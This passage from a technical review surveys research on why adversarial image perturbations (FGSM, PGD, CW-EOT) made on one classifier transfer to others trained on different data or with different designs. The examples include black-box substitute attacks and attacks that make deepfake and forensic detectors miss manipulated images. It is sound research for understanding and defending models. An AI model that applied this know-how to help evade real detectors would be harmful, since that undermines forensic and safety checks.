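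The remaining quantity is gradient alignment, measured as the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. Across pairs of models, it correlated at 0.91 with the target's error under the transferred attack divided by its error under a direct attack. The correlation was 0.69 for Android malware detectors, which Demontis and colleagues attacked with a limit on the number of features changed.

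All of these results concern models whose training images came from one population. The study's closest test of the effect of different data trained the source models on a fifth as many images. With the regularized support vector machine as the source, the average error fell from 69% to 64%, so at least for this source, training on fewer images from the same population reduced transfer only slightly.

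### Nearly perpendicular gradients that still transfer

The cosines between those digit classifiers ranged from 0.12 to 0.88, but they are far smaller for large networks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared the gradients of three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet, on 100 images that all five classified correctly. The average cosine for each pair was between 0.01 and 0.04, so the gradients were very nearly perpendicular. Yet untargeted FGSM images made on one network with ε of about 23/255 fooled the others 54% to 92% of the time. With Gaussian noise of about the same size, the five networks misclassified only 14% to 33% of images.

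Part of the answer is that 0.02 is small without being zero. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in size, with either sign, and here all ten pairs came out positive. (Neighbouring pixels probably have related slopes, which makes chance agreement likelier than this figure suggests, so the consistent sign is the better evidence.)

I don't think the slope at the original image can account for the whole effect, though, and a rough calculation shows why.

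If gradient entries follow a bell curve, the FGSM fraction a equals, on average, the cosine between the two models' gradients. With a = 0.02, the local slope predicts that a step of 23/255 computed on another model will raise the loss only as much as a direct step of about 0.5/255. Kurakin and colleagues needed a direct step of 2/255, four times as large, to halve the accuracy of Inception v3, so something beyond the local slope must help perturbations transfer.

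Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation of transfer in the networks' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the answer changes from one class to another. They took a photograph of an anemone fish and moved away from it in two directions, along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it. Although the five networks' gradients at the photograph pointed in different directions, the regions of this plane where they classified the image correctly had nearly the same outline. That outline was narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. Moving against the gradient should make VGG-16 more certain, but it also reached the boundary much sooner than moving in the random direction, which could not happen if the network's response were linear. These results come from one plane through one image, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove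 it.

The networks' mistakes are also consistent with weak agreement between them. When FGSM images made on VGG-16 fooled two networks at once, the two gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 43% of cases. An untargeted attack needs to push the image out of the correct class's region into any other.

These results are consistent with those of Demontis and colleagues, given the differences in scale. The cosine predicted transfer well for small, fairly smooth models, where it varied widely and a linear approximation was decent. It hardly varied among the ImageNet networks, so other factors determined the ranking. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 had the highest cosine, 0.04, and FGSM images made on one fooled the other 71% to 73% of the time. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had a cosine of 0.02, yet images made on VGG-16 fooled GoogLeNet 92% of the time. Noise of this size also damaged GoogLeNet more than any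 other network, which suggests that the target's vulnerability contributed to the high rate.

### Fragile patterns in the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the same perturbation can fool separately trained networks because of patterns in their training data. In their account, image collections contain many "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using these features. Two classifiers trained on the same kind of images will therefore both learn them, and a perturbation that reverses such a feature for one will reverse it for the other.

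Their experiment is easiest to follow with CIFAR-10, whose ten classes run in a fixed order that includes deer, dog and frog:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the collection.
2. Use it to perturb every training image slightly towards the next class, and give the image that class as its label. A picture of a deer, altered so that the classifier answers "dog", now has the label "dog". A picture of a dog has the label "frog".
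3. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images, which all look mislabelled to a person.
4. Test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their true labels.

The new classifier has never seen a recognizable dog under the label "dog", yet it got 43.7% right in the original experiment, which used an L2 limit of 0.5. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) repeated the procedure with PGD and got 23.7% at 8/255 and 33.2% with an L2 limit of 2.5. The perturbations must have carried some information about real dogs, because if they were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new one should do no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

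How much of that information was fragile is less certain. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features, which survive small changes. In one version of the experiment, he could attribute at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy to such traces. The next-class version is less exposed to this problem, because its robust features are paired with the wrong label and should lead the new classifier to call dogs "frog". Ilyas and colleagues replied that their classifiers followed the fragile patterns more than the visible shapes. Nakkiran's figures support this only in part. His classifier gave the true label more often than the shifted one in the L2 run (33.2% against 27.3%), but less often at 8/255 (23.7% against 40.4%).

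*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are less sharply divided than they seem, and that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, two datasets whose objects look alike to a person would probably share many non-robust features too.

### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran made adversarial examples that work on one network and almost no other. He trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 to attack, plus ten more with different random starting weights. His attack took ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. Each step pushed the attacked network's prediction towards a chosen wrong class and the other ten networks' predictions towards the true class, which removed from the perturbation whatever the networks had in common.

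The resulting images fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained ResNet18 not used in the attack assigned them the chosen class only 0.8% of the time. The rates for ordinary PGD images were 99.6% and 52.1%. When Nakkiran used his images in the relabelling experiment, the new classifier labelled only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%. Without the common part, the classifier learned nothing useful about the classes from the perturbations.

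He also built a problem with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image was all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can solve this problem and withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, where black is −1 and white is +1. After a ResNet18 had trained on 10,000 such images until it memorized the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer on almost every test image.

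The relabelling experiment shows that some adversarial perturbations contain patterns that other networks can learn and use, but Nakkiran's examples show that a network can also be vulnerable without them, through peculiarities of its own. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this in their reply and took it as support for the link between learnable patterns and transfer, since the examples that failed to transfer also contained nothing to learn. For FGSM, this implies that the source model's gradient is probably a mixture of patterns from the data and accidents of training, and that only the patterns have much chance of fooling another model. Neither paper measured this mixture for FGSM.

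### Shared directions, and a dataset that breaks the link

A perturbation can fool a network even if it points somewhat away from the best direction. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions would fool a network on the same image. If a perturbation needs only a fraction α of the best first-order gain, up to 1/α² such directions can exist, or 44 when α = 0.15.

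One experiment on MNIST digits used a variant of FGSM that keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's components and limits the perturbation's L2 norm to 5. For a pair of fully connected networks, it found about 44 directions per image that fooled the source model, of which about 25 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the source's directions, scaled to the same limit, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, shared fewer directions, with about 15 that fooled the source and only about 2 that transferred. Random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

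Measurements of the models' decision boundaries give a similar result. The source model's boundary was an average of 1.64 away from a digit in the adversarial direction, and the target model's boundary was 0.32 from the source's. A perturbation of size 5 easily crosses both. Even when the target was adversarially trained, the gap between the boundaries grew only to 0.63.

In one experiment, Tramèr and colleagues made perturbations without a source model. They averaged the images in each class, subtracted one average from another, and used the signs of the result in place of the signs of a gradient. At ε = 0.3, or about 77/255, this cut accuracy on MNIST to between 2% (for a linear model) and 66% (for a convolutional network). The perturbation is large and the images are very simple, but the experiment shows directly that the data alone can supply a direction that harms several kinds of model.

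Two accurate models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without sharing them, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with a constructed example. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. Both exceeded 98% accuracy, and adversarial examples with an L2 limit of 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels at the centre of every image, giving the two opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

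The product of the two pixels is now always negative for a 3 and positive for a 7. The quadratic model can compute that product and came to depend on it. A linear model can't compute it, and neither pixel alone distinguishes the digits, so the linear model kept using the digit's shape. Both models were still easy to fool, but changing the centre pixels fooled only the quadratic model, and the perturbation that fooled the linear model had no effect on the quadratic one. For a perturbation to transfer, both models have to be vulnerable and also depend on some of the same patterns.

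The models in this example differ but use the same data. Tramèr and colleagues describe a thought experiment that comes closer to a difference in training images, in which two models learn from separate subsets of the pixels, so an attack built for one does not affect the other. Two photo collections could have a similar effect if each contained its own shortcut, such as a faint camera artefact that happens to correlate with one class.

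### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) examined what two networks must have in common for transfer to occur. They wanted to explain why adversarial images transfer between classifiers, while images designed to make vision-language models ignore their safety training had failed to transfer in two earlier studies. Their explanation distinguishes attacks on the input from attacks on a network's internal representation, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

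Two networks can give identical answers to every input but arrange their internal numbers differently. For example, the first network might compute two numbers and use the first as its score, while the second network computes the same two in reverse order and uses the second. Any change to the image affects both scores equally, because the two networks are the same function. But adding 1 to the first internal number raises only the first network's score. When the internal numbers differ by a random rotation, a change to them that harms one network is as likely to help the other as to harm it, and the typical size of this effect shrinks as the number of internal numbers grows. With 512 internal numbers, it is about 3.5% of the harm to the attacked network.

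Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They optimized a single perturbation, applied to either the pixels or a hidden layer, to push 20 images of one class towards another chosen class. The pixel perturbations worked about as well on other networks as on those used to make them, or slightly worse. The hidden-layer perturbations worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on others, although the first layer tested was a partial exception. These attacks were targeted and had limits of 0.25 to 1.0, which would be very large on a 0 to 1 pixel scale, so the results are weak evidence about the transfer rate of FGSM at 8/255.

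The proof is sound, but it assumes that the two networks compute the same function, which is what needs explaining for FGSM. Gupta and colleagues suggest that similar data and similar losses lead to similar functions, and they acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. Their account also implies that comparing hidden layers may be a poor guide to transfer. FGSM alters pixels, so two networks can share adversarial examples even if their internal representations are entirely different.

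### When the training images move apart

A hypothetical example shows how training on different images could make two models' gradients less similar. Suppose each gradient has length 1 and is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one that either dataset would produce, one specific to the model's own dataset, and one specific to its training run. Suppose also that the squared lengths of these parts are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90. Two models trained separately on the same dataset share the first two parts, so their gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.10. Models trained on different datasets share only the first part, which lowers the cosine similarity to 0.06.

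If the straight-slope approximation holds and the bell-curve assumption is reasonable, an FGSM step computed on a model trained on another dataset achieves 60% of the gain it would achieve within one dataset. An attack across datasets at 8/255 should therefore do about as well as an attack within a dataset at 4.8/255. Experimenters can check whether a difference in training images stretches the curve of success against ε along the ε axis, as this predicts, instead of lowering it by a fixed amount. The loss of transfer would be hard to see at a very small ε, where almost nothing transfers, and at a very large one, where almost everything does.

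The factors that Demontis and colleagues identified explain how adversarial examples can transfer better from one model to another than in the reverse direction. The cosine between the two models' gradients is the same in both directions, but the size of the target's gradient and the stability of the source's gradient depend on which model is the source. Training on blurred images could plausibly change both.

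If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the number of shared photographs shouldn't matter in itself. Two halves of one collection contain the same fragile patterns, so transfer between models trained on them should match the baseline despite the halves sharing no images. Replacing the breeds in a cats-and-dogs collection should reduce transfer only to the extent that the new breeds have different predictive patterns. The same pattern could also predict opposite classes in two collections. If most cats in one collection and most dogs in the other sit on grass, a faint green tint counts as evidence for "cat" in one model and "dog" in the other. An FGSM step that removes green from a cat picture to fool the first model would then make the second more confident in the right answer. The alignment for that pattern is negative, and if enough patterns were like it, FGSM would cause fewer errors than random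 noise.

Transfer falls short of 100% even within one dataset. Nakkiran's result suggests that this is because the part of a gradient specific to one training run does not help fool another model.

Tramèr and colleagues' geometric analysis suggests that transfer may fall gradually at first as the two models' decision boundaries move apart. In their MNIST measurements, a perturbation of size 5 went 3.36 past the source model's boundary, ten times the average gap between the boundaries, so the gap could widen a good deal before most attacks failed. But their experiment with altered digits shows that transfer can vanish while both models stay accurate and vulnerable, once they depend on separate patterns.

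Gupta and colleagues explain transfer mainly by how similarly the two models respond around the attacked images. Models trained on different collections may respond similarly to images typical of both collections but differently to kinds of images found in only one.

These expectations largely overlap, because shared patterns in the data are one reason that gradients align and boundaries lie close together. They differ most clearly for two networks of the same design trained from scratch on datasets with almost no predictive patterns in common. If shared patterns are the main cause of transfer, an FGSM perturbation made on one of these networks should fool the other little more often than noise of the same size does. A success rate well above that of noise would mean that the network design, or some property common to nearly all photographs, also makes the gradients agree.

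## Models trained for the same task on different images

Randomly splitting one image collection between two models is the mildest way to vary their training images, since both learn the same classes from the same population but share no images. Larger changes involve using different animal breeds, cameras or source websites. Researchers have tested all of these, but mostly with attacks other than FGSM.

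### Two halves of MNIST

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), a year before FGSM existed, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained two fully connected networks on the first half, a small one with two hidden layers of 100 units and a larger one with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. They trained a second small one on the other half. All three networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits.

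Their attack used the L-BFGS optimizer to search for the smallest change, measured by total squared difference, that made the source network output a chosen wrong label. The altered image lies just beyond the source's decision boundary, so Szegedy and colleagues also tested an enlarged version of each change. The table gives the percentage of altered test digits that each network misclassified. Size in the table is the root-mean-square change per pixel on the 0 to 1 scale. Before clipping, an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.1 has the same size as the enlarged changes.

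| Perturbation made on | Size | Target: small, half 1 | Target: large, half 1 | Target: small, half 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, half 1 | 0.062 | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Large, half 1 | 0.059 | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 |
| Small, half 2 | 0.058 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Small, half 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Large, half 1 | 0.1 | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| Small, half 2 | 0.1 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
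| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Enlarged perturbations made on the small network trained on the same half as the large network fooled the large network 98% of the time, compared with 50% for those made on the small network trained on the other half. Enlarged perturbations made on the large network fooled the small network trained on the same half 96% of the time and the one trained on the other half 22% of the time. All the enlarged perturbations caused far more errors than noise of the same size.

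These falls don't fit well with Ilyas and colleagues' account of shared fragile patterns, since two random halves of MNIST contain the same patterns. Most likely, each network also fitted details of its own 30,000 images, since all three classified all their training digits correctly but made errors on more than 2% of the other half. Demontis and colleagues later found a similar weakness in complex source models. The attack probably made the falls larger, because it searches for the smallest change that fools one network. FGSM doesn't do this, so its examples might lose less of their effect. Szegedy and colleagues also trained only one network of each kind, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the gap.

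### A hundred handmade digits

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used FGSM with a source model whose first training images came from outside the target model's dataset. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained the target on them without revealing its design or weights. The target classified about 95% of digits correctly. For the source, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, ten of each, and converted them to the MNIST format. They built a second source from 150 MNIST test images for comparison.

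Both sets were too small to train a good digit classifier, so Papernot and colleagues enlarged them. They used the target to label the images and trained the source on the results. They then made a copy of each image, shifting every pixel value up or down by 0.1 according to the sign of the slope of the source's output for that pixel. They labeled the copies with the target and trained the source again on the larger set. Six rounds of this turned 100 images into 6,400, and 150 into 9,600.

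At ε = 0.3 (about 77/255), the target misclassified 78.72% of the FGSM images made from MNIST test digits with the handmade source and 84.24% of those made with the MNIST source. The handmade source was less effective at every ε tested except 0.2, but the gap was always small, even though it classified only 67% of unmodified MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 81% for the MNIST source. Low accuracy may not make a source much less effective. In a similar experiment on traffic signs, FGSM images from a source that was 60% accurate transferred about as well as, or better than, those from sources that were 71% accurate.

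The 5.5-point gap is weak evidence about training data, because the source was trained to imitate the target and the 100 drawings were only a starting point. The MNIST source also had 50% more images. The experiment shows that an attacker who can query the target needs almost no data from the target's training distribution, though an attacker who can't query it may do much worse.

### Cats and dogs of different breeds

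Vigilanza Lorenzo's 2022 thesis is the closest direct test of how FGSM transfer changes as two training sets become less similar. The attacker trains a source model to classify cats and dogs, using his own labelled photographs, and never queries the target model. The two models were trained on identical photographs, on overlapping sets with ten breeds in common (slightly less than half of the images), or on disjoint sets of 18 breeds each.

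He used GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 as both sources and targets. He gave each pretrained network a new final layer with two outputs, then trained all the weights for up to nine passes through the data. The targets classified 95% to 100% of unaltered images correctly in every condition, so differences in clean accuracy could explain only a few percentage points of any difference under attack. He then attacked 200 images with FGSM and 40-step PGD, both at a perturbation size of 0.1, and measured the targets' accuracy again.

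Transfer was strongest when the source and target models had identical training data and weakest when they were trained on disjoint breeds. Overlapping training data gave similar results to identical data, except that GoogLeNet became harder to fool unless the source was also a GoogLeNet. Targets were more resistant when the breeds were disjoint, but their accuracy still fell well below its clean level. With a well-chosen source, some targets' accuracy fell below chance (50%), but those drops came from PGD attacks.

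For FGSM, the thesis indicates the direction of the trend but not its size, because Vigilanza Lorenzo published the accuracies under attack only as graphs and described the trend in words. In a poster about the same project dated five weeks earlier, *Adversarial Attack Via Model Substitution* (2022), he called transfer between similar models "comparable" across the three conditions. The two descriptions are compatible if the decline was modest, but the difference between them is a reason for caution about the decline.

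The perturbation size is also uncertain, because he didn't state the pixel scale. On a 0 to 1 scale, 0.1 is about 26/255, which people can usually see, but he described the changes as imperceptible. Pretrained networks often expect pixel values divided by a standard deviation of about 0.225, and on that scale 0.1 is only about 6/255.

The design has other limits. He drew the 200 attacked images from the whole collection, so they almost certainly included some that the models had trained on. He ran no noise control. He also did not measure how similar the training sets were, but treated them as similar because both showed cats and dogs. Two random selections of breeds may be very similar as training data, in which case the disjoint condition was a mild test.

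He also tested whether the source and target relied on the same non-robust features. He used PGD to make about 500 images that fooled all three members of a separate group of networks, then compared the source's and target's accuracy on them. The accuracies were within 15 percentage points of each other for some pairs, but 27 points apart for the GoogLeNets trained on identical data. He called the results inconclusive. Even close agreement would not have shown that the networks relied on the same features, because two networks can have the same accuracy while misclassifying different images.

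### Shared pretraining

Vigilanza Lorenzo hoped retraining all the weights of his ImageNet-pretrained networks would make them different enough for his experiment to resemble a realistic attack. A much larger experiment by Mamede and colleagues suggests that retraining doesn't remove the effect of shared pretraining.

The study used 60 deepfake detectors, which classify a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. Each detector had a different combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Three of the backbones, or main network designs, were convolutional networks, and three were transformers, which compare patches across the whole image. Pretraining used either ImageNet or a face-recognition task. The training sets contained the same authentic pictures but different fakes. Four sets each used one method of making fakes (swapping faces, transferring expressions,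 synthesizing whole faces or editing faces), and the fifth used all four.

Mamede and colleagues used each of 60 detectors to alter the same 2,000 fakes so that it would classify them as authentic. They then tested the altered images on the other 59 detectors, which gave 3,540 ordered source-target pairs for each attack. They calculated success rates using only fakes that the target had detected before the attack. They used two attacks other than FGSM, both of which kept every pixel change within 8/255. AutoAttack combined two gradient-based attacks with a random search. CW-EOT took 100 steps and averaged over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, so that the perturbation would still work after such changes.

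Simple averages could mislead here, because pairs with the same training data may also differ from the rest in other ways. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared pairs with the same combination of backbones and pretraining. For example, when the source is a ResNet-34 pretrained on faces and the target is a Swin-T pretrained on ImageNet, there are four pairs with the same training data and 12 with different data, excluding detectors trained on all four kinds of fake. The researchers subtracted the average success rate of the 12 from that of the four, repeated this for 132 combinations, and averaged the differences. The table gives the resulting gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

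| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

Shared training data raised CW-EOT's success rate by 19 points, a very large gain given that its average over all pairs was 19.52%. It raised AutoAttack's success rate by only about three points, against an average of 7.21%. The detectors, images and perturbation limit were the same for both attacks, so the effect of training data on transfer depends on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack may exploit details of a backbone's decision boundary, while CW-EOT may exploit patterns that different backbones learn from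 the same data. They did not measure gradients or internal representations to check this. For FGSM, either a shared backbone or shared training data could matter more.

The pretraining result is partly a result about images too. Sharing both a backbone and its pretraining means starting from the same weights, which could explain higher transfer without any role for the pretraining images. But 750 of the 870 matched comparisons for pretraining involved two different backbones, which can't start from the same weights. What those detectors shared was the images and task they had first learned from, and this still affected transfer after 51 further passes through the deepfake data. (The two kinds of pretraining also came with different training settings and, for most backbones, different scaling of pixel values, so the images may not explain the whole gain.)

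In the Delft thesis, ImageNet pretraining probably made the disjoint condition look more favourable to the attacker than it would have with networks trained from scratch. The size of this effect for FGSM is unknown.

Overlap between training sets was also a poor predictor of transfer on its own. The training set for the broadly trained detectors covered all four kinds of fake and included every image in the narrower sets. Under CW-EOT, transfer between these detectors and those trained only on swapped, re-enacted or synthesized faces ranged from 24% to 34%, but it was 13% to 14% with detectors trained only on edited faces. These figures are plain averages, not matched comparisons. Transfer was not consistently higher from broad to narrow detectors or from narrow to broad.

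A low average can also hide a serious weakness, because different sources fool a target on different images. Mamede and colleagues calculated how many fakes would get past a target if the attacker could choose the best source for each image, excluding sources that had the target's backbone or its complete set of training fakes. The average success rate was 62.59% for CW-EOT and 29.71% for AutoAttack. An attacker would need feedback from the target to choose the best source every time, so these figures are upper limits for the sources tested.

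### Photographs from different cameras

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) varied the cameras rather than the subjects. They used about 2,000 uncompressed photographs from RAISE, taken with three cameras, and about 2,000 high-quality JPEGs from VISION, taken with phones and tablets. They trained networks to detect traces of editing in small greyscale patches. One task was to detect median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 5 × 5 square around it, and the other was to detect whether a picture had been shrunk to 0.8 of its original size.

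The source was always BSnet, a network with three convolutional layers, and the target was either GCnet, which has nine, or another BSnet. The attack was always I-FGSM, with up to ten steps, although Barni and colleagues call it "FGSM" when they discuss the results. It fooled the source every time, and the table gives the percentage of attacked images that also fooled the target, for step sizes of 0.01 and 0.001.

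| Source and target | Resizing, 0.01 | Resizing, 0.001 | Median filtering, 0.01 | Median filtering, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSnet on RAISE → BSnet on VISION | 69.2 | 4.9 | 84.5 | 4 |
| BSnet on VISION → BSnet on RAISE | 0.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 7 |
| BSnet on RAISE → GCnet on RAISE | 0.2 | 0.2 | 82.5 | 18.1 |
| BSnet on VISION → GCnet on RAISE | 0.4 | 0.2 | 79.6 | 0.8 |

These results may be closer to FGSM than the attack's name suggests. Barni and colleagues describe an attack that repeats a step of fixed size until the source model misclassifies the image. With the larger step size, 0.01, the largest change to any pixel in an image averaged 2.55/255, which equals one step. Most of the attacks therefore probably succeeded after one step, which would make them FGSM at about 2.55/255, though Barni and colleagues do not report this.

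With the larger step, attacks on median-filtering detectors transferred well even to detectors with a different design trained on different photographs. Attacks on resizing detectors failed almost completely in three of the four cases. Barni and colleagues suggest that median filtering with such a large window is easy to detect, so shallow and deep networks learn similar features. BSnet's accuracy on clean images supports this only slightly, since it was 98.1% to 99.5% for median filtering and 96.6% to 97.5% for resizing.

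A more specific reason may lie in the traces each operation leaves. A 5 × 5 median filter removes most fine variation in a patch, whatever camera took the picture, and almost any network can use the resulting smoothness to detect the filtering. Shrinking a picture mixes neighbouring pixels and leaves much fainter regularities between them. Phones and cameras also leave faint regularities through compression and other processing. A resizing detector may therefore depend on details peculiar to one image collection or one network design. Barni and colleagues did not test this explanation.

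The difference between the two collections would not fully explain why resizing attacks transferred 69.2% of the time from RAISE to VISION but 0.2% of the time from VISION to RAISE, because that difference is the same in both directions. The VISION detector may have been easier to fool, or it may have used the patterns that the RAISE detector depended on while also depending on others that the RAISE detector did not use. Chance differences in training could also be responsible, since each combination of task, design and collection had only one network.

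In Barni and colleagues' median-filtering tests, changing pixels by about 1% of the brightness range fooled the other network at least 79.6% of the time in every combination they tried. Their conclusion that adversarial examples against forensic detectors generally do not transfer is therefore too broad. The attacks with the smaller step changed pixels by only about a quarter of one brightness level, so it is unsurprising that they failed on other networks.

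### Search engines and class balance

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) varied the three factors in the acronym, "Dataset soUrces, Model architecture and Balance", in one experiment. They collected pictures from Bing and Google for three tasks, which were telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. After removing duplicates and unsuitable pictures, they kept 10,000 from each search engine for each task. They fine-tuned AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11 on training sets in which one class made up 50%, 40%, 30% or 20% of the images. They then used each of the 72 resulting models to attack every model for the same task.

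Alecci and colleagues tested FGSM as one of seven attacks that used a model's gradients or scores. They published its success rates only as a bar chart, and their written conclusions cover the attacks together. Attacks transferred much better between models of the same design, whether or not their training images came from the same search engine. Most attacks almost failed between models of different designs. Shared pretraining may have reduced the effect of the search engine here too, because fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned from other images.

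The direct analysis of image source compares attacks from Bing-trained models on Google-trained ones with attacks in the opposite direction. The sources differ in both groups, so the comparison doesn't measure how a mismatch affects success rates. For cats and dogs, the two distributions of success rates were nearly the same. For men and women, attacks on the Google-trained models succeeded somewhat more often, and those models were also less accurate on clean images.

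Perturbation size also complicates the results, because ε could differ between sources. For each source, Alecci and colleagues chose the ε between 0.01 and 0.3 that fooled the source most often while keeping the average structural similarity to the original at 0.4 or more (1 means identical). Perturbations at the largest values of ε were plainly visible.

Class balance strongly affected transfer, at least for TI-FGSM, an iterative attack designed to transfer. On the men-and-women task, images from a class that made up only 20% of the target's training set were easy to push into the majority class, and pushing images the other way was very hard. Vigilanza Lorenzo saw something similar with PGD. Most of the images that fooled his whole group of networks were cats, although cats made up only about 30% of the collection. His random choice of breeds could also have given source and target different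 proportions of cats, which would have changed transfer regardless of how the breeds looked.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the same scheme to five deepfake detectors. At ε = 9/255, FGSM caused errors on 71.7% of attacked images when source and target were the same detector and on 56.5% when their designs differed. On images from another collection, Celeb-DF-V2, the rates were 48.4% and 49.2% respectively. Only the attacked images changed in this "cross-dataset" test, because every detector had been trained on the same collection, FaceForensics++.

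The lower rates on Celeb-DF-V2 therefore don't measure transfer between models with different training data. They are also strange, because PGD run directly on a detector succeeded on 99.6% of FaceForensics++ images but only 65.1% of Celeb-DF-V2 images. A direct attack of that strength on a detector should succeed on most images, even ones unlike its training data, so something in the attack or in how successes were counted may have lowered all the Celeb-DF-V2 rates.

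### Data or architecture

Some of these experiments allow a fair comparison between the effects of training images and network design. In Barni and colleagues' median-filtering results, for example, attacks from a BSnet trained on RAISE succeeded against a GCnet trained on RAISE 82.5% of the time. When the BSnet was trained on VISION instead, the success rate fell by about three percentage points, to 79.6%. Attacks from the VISION-trained BSnet succeeded about 15 percentage points less often against the RAISE-trained GCnet than against a RAISE-trained BSnet.

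Papernot and colleagues also tested different source designs against their own digit classifier, using FGSM at ε = 0.4. The transfer rate was 75.74% for a source with the target's design and between 43.48% and 65.95% for eight other designs. They described the effect of design as limited, but it was larger than the gap between their MNIST and handmade sources. The table lists the losses in percentage points, with negative numbers where transfer improved.

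| Study and attack | Loss from different training images | Loss from a different design |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, enlarged L-BFGS | 48 and 74 | 21 and −23 |
| Papernot and colleagues, FGSM with queries | 5.5 (ε = 0.3) | 10 to 32 (ε = 0.4) |
| Barni and colleagues, median filtering, step 0.01 | 3 | 15 |
| Barni and colleagues, median filtering, step 0.001 | 17 | 6 |
| Mamede and colleagues, AutoAttack | 3 | 22 |
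| Mamede and colleagues, CW-EOT | 19 | 13 |

Neither similar training data nor similar model design is consistently more important. Their order reverses between two attacks on the same deepfake detectors, and between two step sizes on the same median-filtering detectors. The second reversal may partly arise because the larger step fooled most targets in any case and the smaller one fooled few, which limited how far the rates could change. The design changes also aren't comparable across studies, since Szegedy and colleagues changed layer widths, while Mamede and colleagues sometimes replaced a convolutional network with a transformer. Vigilanza Lorenzo, using FGSM and PGD, found that similar data and similar designs both helped, but gave no figures to rank them.

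Transfer between models trained on disjoint random halves of MNIST fell by 48 to 74 points, the largest loss in the table, although the two halves had the most similar image distributions. In the later experiments, the matched condition used the same training images for both models, so the effect of similar distributions is mixed with the effect of shared images. When Vigilanza Lorenzo moved from identical to disjoint breeds, he removed the shared photographs as well as the shared breeds. Mamede and colleagues' gain from shared training data likewise combines the effect of seeing the same kind of fake with that of seeing the very same fakes. Separating the two effects requires training the source and target on different photographs of the same breeds, or on different fakes made by the same methods.

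## Models trained on different classes or kinds of image

A source model trained only on traffic signs has no true label for a photograph of a cat. To run FGSM on it anyway, in the hope of fooling a classifier of animals, the attacker can use the source's own answer, ŷ, in place of the true label:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, ŷ))

If the source model assigns the cat image a probability of 0.4 of being a stop sign, this step tends to lower that probability. It will harm the animal classifier only if some of the pixel patterns that led to the "stop sign" prediction also affect that classifier's output.

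### What counts as success

Untargeted success is still easy to define, because the target has a label for the cat and the attack succeeds if the target outputs a different one. Some researchers use a looser measure, the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes. This includes changes from one wrong class to another and accidental corrections. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the fooling rate would be between 32% and 48%, because it would count the 280 new errors, the 40 corrections and any of the 160 remaining errors that moved to a different wrong class.

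Targeted success requires a link between the two sets of classes. For example, an attacker who wants the target model to classify an image as "snake", but whose source model has no snake class, can push the image towards the source's "lizard" class and count how often the target outputs "snake". Consistent success is better evidence that the models share patterns than an untargeted error is, because ordinary image damage also causes errors but rarely the one the attacker chose. If the target has ten classes and its outputs are unrelated to the attacker's choice, the attack will still appear to succeed by chance about 10% of the time.

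### Removing shared images, then shared labels

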